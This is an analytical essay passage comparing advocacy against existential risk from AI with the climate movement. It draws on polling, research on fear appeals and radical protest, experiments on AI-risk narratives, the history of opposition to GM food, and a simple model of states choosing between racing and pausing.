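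These were still mostly appeals by eminent people to other eminent people, and they reached their audience. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November.

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in the spring of 2023, tried protest instead. It wants an international treaty to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its crowds were small, with several dozen people at its demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025.

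In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter, which called on laboratories to stop, the statement made public consent a condition of resuming work. The signatories included computer scientists, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute, cite its polling, which found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

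AI industry workers also began to speak publicly. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn people about AI's dangers without being punished. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own letter, two months before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic.

The climate movement started with experts too. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research. They signed a climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Mass street protests came much later. More than 300,000 people marched in New York in 2014, and millions joined the school strikes of September 2019. Disruptive groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil appeared around then or soon after.

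Climate campaigners took about a quarter of a century to get from Hansen's testimony to mass marches, while AI campaigners held a small protest about two months after an open letter. But the climate movement could draw on an older environmental movement. Around 20 million Americans had taken part in the first Earth Day in 1970, mostly because of smog, dirty rivers and other things they could see or smell. Campaigners against human extinction have no older movement like this to draw on. They might find allies among people who object to AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs or local data centres, though people worried about higher electricity bills may lose interest once the data centre is built elsewhere.

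### Seven points of comparison

| | Climate advocacy | Existential-risk campaigns, mostly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | Frequent floods, fires and heatwaves, though people dispute their causes | No example of the feared outcome; some incidents and test results |
| Scientific authority | The IPCC, whose main summaries governments approve line by line | The International AI Safety Report, whose expert authors describe deep disagreement |
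| Mass base | Old organisations with millions of members; very large marches | Many signatures, small protests |
| What campaigners demand, and of whom | Lower emissions from almost everybody | A halt or strict controls, mainly for a few companies |
| Cost to households | Visible, in fuel, heating and travel | Mostly hidden, in later products and treatments |
| Conduct of industry | Fossil-fuel firms paid for doubt about the science | Executives voice the warning, keep building and often resist particular laws |
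| Partisan division in the United States | Small in the 1990s, very wide by 2010 | Small in 2023, larger in 2026 |

Climate advocates can cite stronger scientific authority than campaigners on AI risk can. In 2021 the IPCC called it unequivocal that human activity had warmed the planet, and even governments that disliked this conclusion had approved the sentence. The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025, is the work of about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It reports that some experts think loss of control over AI is implausible, while others think it is likely. A campaigner can honestly cite the report as evidence that serious people are worried, but not that the question is settled.

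Campaigners may be able to win at least a modest agreement before the science is settled. When the IPCC published its first report in 1990, scientists could not yet confirm that humans had caused the warming observed so far. Governments still signed the climate convention two years later. It set no binding limits on emissions, and the harder bargaining began when countries had to accept such limits.

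Cost is less of an obstacle for the AI campaigns than for climate advocates, as long as the campaigns ask for limits on companies and not on citizens. Swiss voters rejected a climate law that would have raised fuel prices and accepted one that did not, and a pause on research at a few companies would be more like the second law.

Industry's conduct also seems to favour AI campaigners. Oil companies knew much about warming from their own scientists, yet from 1989 many funded the Global Climate Coalition, which disputed the evidence and opposed limits on emissions. BP later promoted the personal carbon footprint, which directed attention to customers' choices. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compared many ways of encouraging people to act, found that telling them about their footprints did not change their behaviour.

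AI executives, by contrast, have told the public that their own products might kill everyone. That makes the warning harder to dismiss as the fantasy of outsiders, although some people suspect it is advertising or an attempt to win rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The industry still spends money on politics as other industries do. In August 2025 investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The oil industry organised against climate policy once binding limits looked possible, and AI firms may increasingly do the same as limits on them become more likely.

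American opinion on climate change has become more divided by party. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. Both parties' presidential candidates still supported a cap on emissions that year. The division became much worse after 2009, when a Democratic president tried to pass a cap and most Republicans in Congress opposed it.

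Opinion on AI could easily split along party lines, as opinion on climate did. In 2023, roughly equal shares of both parties saw AI as a threat to humanity, but by September 2026 people who had voted against Trump were noticeably more supportive of a pause than his voters were. The superintelligence statement was a sensible attempt to prevent this split, because a Republican who distrusts a computer scientist may trust Bannon. Still, the climate record suggests that agreement between the parties, though easy to keep while nothing is at stake, becomes hard to keep once a president takes a side.

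### Whether fear persuades

Campaigners who warn of extinction have to decide how much to frighten people. *Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on messages that try to change people's behaviour by scaring them. The analysis covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and over 27,000 people, from experiments run between 1962 and 2014 (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015).

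On average, the more frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 of a standard deviation. This means that a random person who saw the more frightening message would be more persuaded than a random person from the other group about 58 per cent of the time. The effect was larger when the message also included what people could do about the danger, and when it recommended a single action instead of a repeated one. Signing a petition or voting in a referendum is much closer to a single action than cutting one's consumption for life.

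Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said they could identify no circumstances in which fear-based messages backfired. But she pointed out, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), that the experiments compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought teaching people the skills they needed would usually work better.

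Other researchers are more skeptical of fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which critics argue that frightened people become defensive and that such messages work only in rare cases. The results depend heavily on whether researchers measure what people say or what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found bigger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Ryoko Sato and Yoshito Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, and adding frightening content did not change how many got vaccinated.

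Nearly all this research concerned dangers to the listener's own health, which she could reduce by herself. Nobody can get vaccinated against nuclear war. Climate change is a better comparison in this respect, and the largest experiment on it gives a more awkward answer. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They assigned participants at random to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They then measured four things:

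1. belief in climate change;
2. support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax;
3. willingness to share climate information on social media;
4. effort on a dull task of picking out certain numbers, in which each of up to eight completed pages paid for a real tree.

One of the 11 was a gloomy account of the consequences of climate change, meant to provoke negative emotions. It raised sharing by about 12 percentage points, more than any of the others. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group, and it also seemed to reduce support for climate policy among those who started out doubtful about climate change. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future increased policy support the most, but only by 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

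The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and participants may have run out of patience before the tree-planting task, which always came last. The reduction is therefore not enough to conclude that gloom makes people give up. In an analysis that allowed for time spent, five of the other exercises appeared to increase planting, though some of the negative effects remained. Half of all participants completed every page, which also left little room for any exercise to increase planting.

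The result on sharing is more worrying for campaigners. An organisation that judges its messages by how widely people share them would choose the gloomy version, and might never find out that it had lost doubters' support. Experts would probably not have warned it, since academics' predictions of the effects on tree planting in a linked forecasting exercise were no more accurate than assuming no effect.

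The effects were small partly because average belief was already about 86 out of 100 and average support for policy about 72. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that governments may therefore need to act on their own initiative instead of waiting for more public pressure. If so, climate advocates are in much the same position as advocates of world institutions, in that the public mostly agrees with them but politicians see little reason to act.

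### Radical protest

Some activists hope that extreme tactics will make moderate groups look reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this the radical flank effect. He studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that moderate groups gained money when radical action peaked, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine sympathetic to protest. Donations could have risen for other reasons, so later researchers turned to experiments.

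Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments, with 2,772 people in total, about invented groups in the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two further studies, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded a property and sprayed it with paint. Those who read about the blockade thought worse of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

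A real campaign produced similar results. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, rising more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But among people with little sympathy for moderate groups, greater awareness tended to go with lower support for climate policies.

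As with the AI incidents, there was no unaffected group to compare with. People who care about the climate are also the most likely to notice a climate protest. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* discusses this problem in relation to earlier British surveys, which also found no fall in support for climate policies after disruptive protests.

Press coverage probably matters too. *Do Words Matter* (2026) found that people's judgement of activism is associated with how the media describe it and which tactics activists choose, and that this judgement is associated with people's willingness to bear a cost for climate action. These associations can't show that more favourable coverage would make people more willing to bear that cost. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a University of Hamburg summary of research on radical protest, advises activists to ask whether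 the public regards a tactic as legitimate as well as whether it attracts attention.

Campaigns about AI already have a small radical flank. Activists have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and in September 2025 two men went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a radical flank helps a cause by making its other groups look moderate. The climate movement had Friends of the Earth, which half of Britain already supported, whereas few people could name a moderate organisation that campaigns against human extinction. A protester who blocks a road to prevent extinction may well be the first person the public associates with that cause.

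### Experiments on warnings about AI

Critics of existential-risk campaigns say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, and *Big bang, low bar* describes and disputes it. A campaign that made people care less about present harms would lose natural allies.

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether stories about existential risk from AI distract people from its present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). A control group read nothing. Everyone else read five news headlines with short introductions, all about AI as a threat to humanity, all about its present harms, or all about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real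 headlines in a single style so that only the content would differ.

In the first and third experiments, the stories about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The stories did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction for multiple tests, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

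This is good evidence against the idea that an individual who starts to worry about extinction must stop worrying about bias, but it doesn't settle whether institutions get distracted. Governments and foundations have limited money and staff, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also tested only the effects of five headlines in a single sitting. Months of coverage might have a larger effect, and so might a rival set of headlines the next morning.

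A live event can have more effect than a headline, but the best-known measurement of such an effect is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the paper, gave the talk. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Kestin, a physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the talk.

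The 89 respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something about as bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but respondents were choosing between seven ranges, so the median could only move in jumps. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four respondents did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

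The audience also did not resemble the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent already thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement in 2023, and only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. There was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected.

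Newcomers and experts responded differently. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits the climate experiments, in which many exercises changed beliefs most among people who were uncertain. It should also worry campaigners a little, because an hour's talk raised newcomers' estimates by 12 points on average, and a good speaker on the other side could perhaps undo that in another hour.

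### Organising before the trigger

Some advocates of a pause in AI development argue that the effect of a frightening event depends on who has organised beforehand. Their favourite example is European opposition to genetically modified food, which won severe restrictions although the food had harmed nobody.

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes, and it sold well. A month later the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it badly damaged Europeans' trust in advice about food safety. That autumn the first American GM soya arrived, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said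 on television that GM potatoes had damaged the health of rats. The Royal Society later judged his experiment badly flawed, but by then several British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products.

The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Green parties and environmental groups had campaigned on the subject since the 1980s, so they had arguments, members and contacts with journalists ready when GM soya arrived. They were also helped by European rules that had required official approval since 1990 before anyone released a GM organism, which meant ministers could block new crops by withholding approval instead of passing a ban.

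The United States is a rough test of how much the organising mattered. American activists had also fought biotechnology since the 1980s, and their trigger came in September 2000, when StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals, turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Yet American regulators kept approving GM crops and farmers kept planting them. Americans had not been through mad cow disease and trusted their food regulators more, and more than half of the American soya crop was already genetically modified by then. Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), also stress the structure of the industry. A few European supermarket chains competed fiercely for customers, so activists could win by frightening a handful of managers.

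Organising beforehand therefore seems helpful, and perhaps necessary, but not enough on its own. Advocates also chose this example after it had succeeded. A fair test would include all the groups that prepared for years and either never had a triggering event or had one and failed.

It still counts against the claim that publics accept limits only after catastrophe, since a scandal in a different industry was enough. But shoppers gave up almost nothing under the restrictions, because ordinary tomatoes and soya were on sale at similar prices and the early GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies. Swiss voters treated limits differently depending on how much they would lose. In June 1998 two-thirds of them rejected an initiative that would have banned GM animals, including those used in medical research, and the release of GM organisms. In November 2005, 56 per cent approved a narrower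 five-year ban on growing GM crops, which parliament has extended several times since.

The campaign against GM foods is an uncomfortable model to copy because large scientific reviews have found no evidence that the GM foods on sale are more dangerous to eat than other foods. Preparation makes a movement more powerful whether or not it is right, and companies can prepare too.

### Where the climate comparison misleads

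Much of the progress in climate policy came from engineering, though people who compare it with campaigns about existential risk often treat it as a case of failed persuasion. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s, partly because governments had subsidised them, and many countries could then cut emissions and save money. No invention is likely to make a ban on superintelligence cheaper in the same way. If AI keeps improving, a pause will mean giving up more benefits each year, so restraint may become politically harder.

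Climate and AI campaigns also differ in how many people must change. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, and they depend on a small number of chip makers. Climate campaigners need mass consent because almost everyone has to do something. AI campaigners might succeed by persuading two governments and a few boards of directors, as long as the public doesn't object. The lack of a mass movement would then be less of a handicap than it appears from the table. But this advantage could disappear if dangerous systems became cheap enough for anyone to run.

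Each country also has an incentive to leave climate action to others, because it pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with the world. Roussel and colleagues argue that superintelligence need not create the same incentive. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of a disaster that would ruin both. A state that thinks the disaster bad enough does better to pause, even if its rival races.

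A simplified version of the sum shows how this works. Suppose a state that races is certain to win unless disaster strikes. Count a safe win as 1, a pause as 0 and a disaster as a loss of *C*. Racing is then worth

(0.85 × 1) − (0.15 × *C*),

which falls below zero once *C* is greater than about 5.7. A government that considered losing control of AI six times as bad as winning the race was good would pause out of self-interest.

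If that is right, persuading people that the danger is real could change what governments want, as well as making them feel guilty about ignoring it. But the calculation assumes that both governments believe the risk is 15 per cent. A government that put it at 1 per cent would keep racing until *C* reached 99. Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a stable pause currently look limited. Their evidence that the perceived danger is rising comes largely from open letters and polls, which may be a poor guide to what ministers in Washington or Beijing believe.

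When climate campaigners lose a vote, more warming follows, but they can try again after the next flood or election, and a late cut in emissions still prevents some harm. Whether campaigners against extinction have time to try again depends on the risk. The annual chance of an asteroid impact hardly changes from one decade to the next, so a ten-year delay adds very little danger. But if a technology could escape control within those ten years, a movement that grew only as fast as the climate movement might be too late to prevent it.
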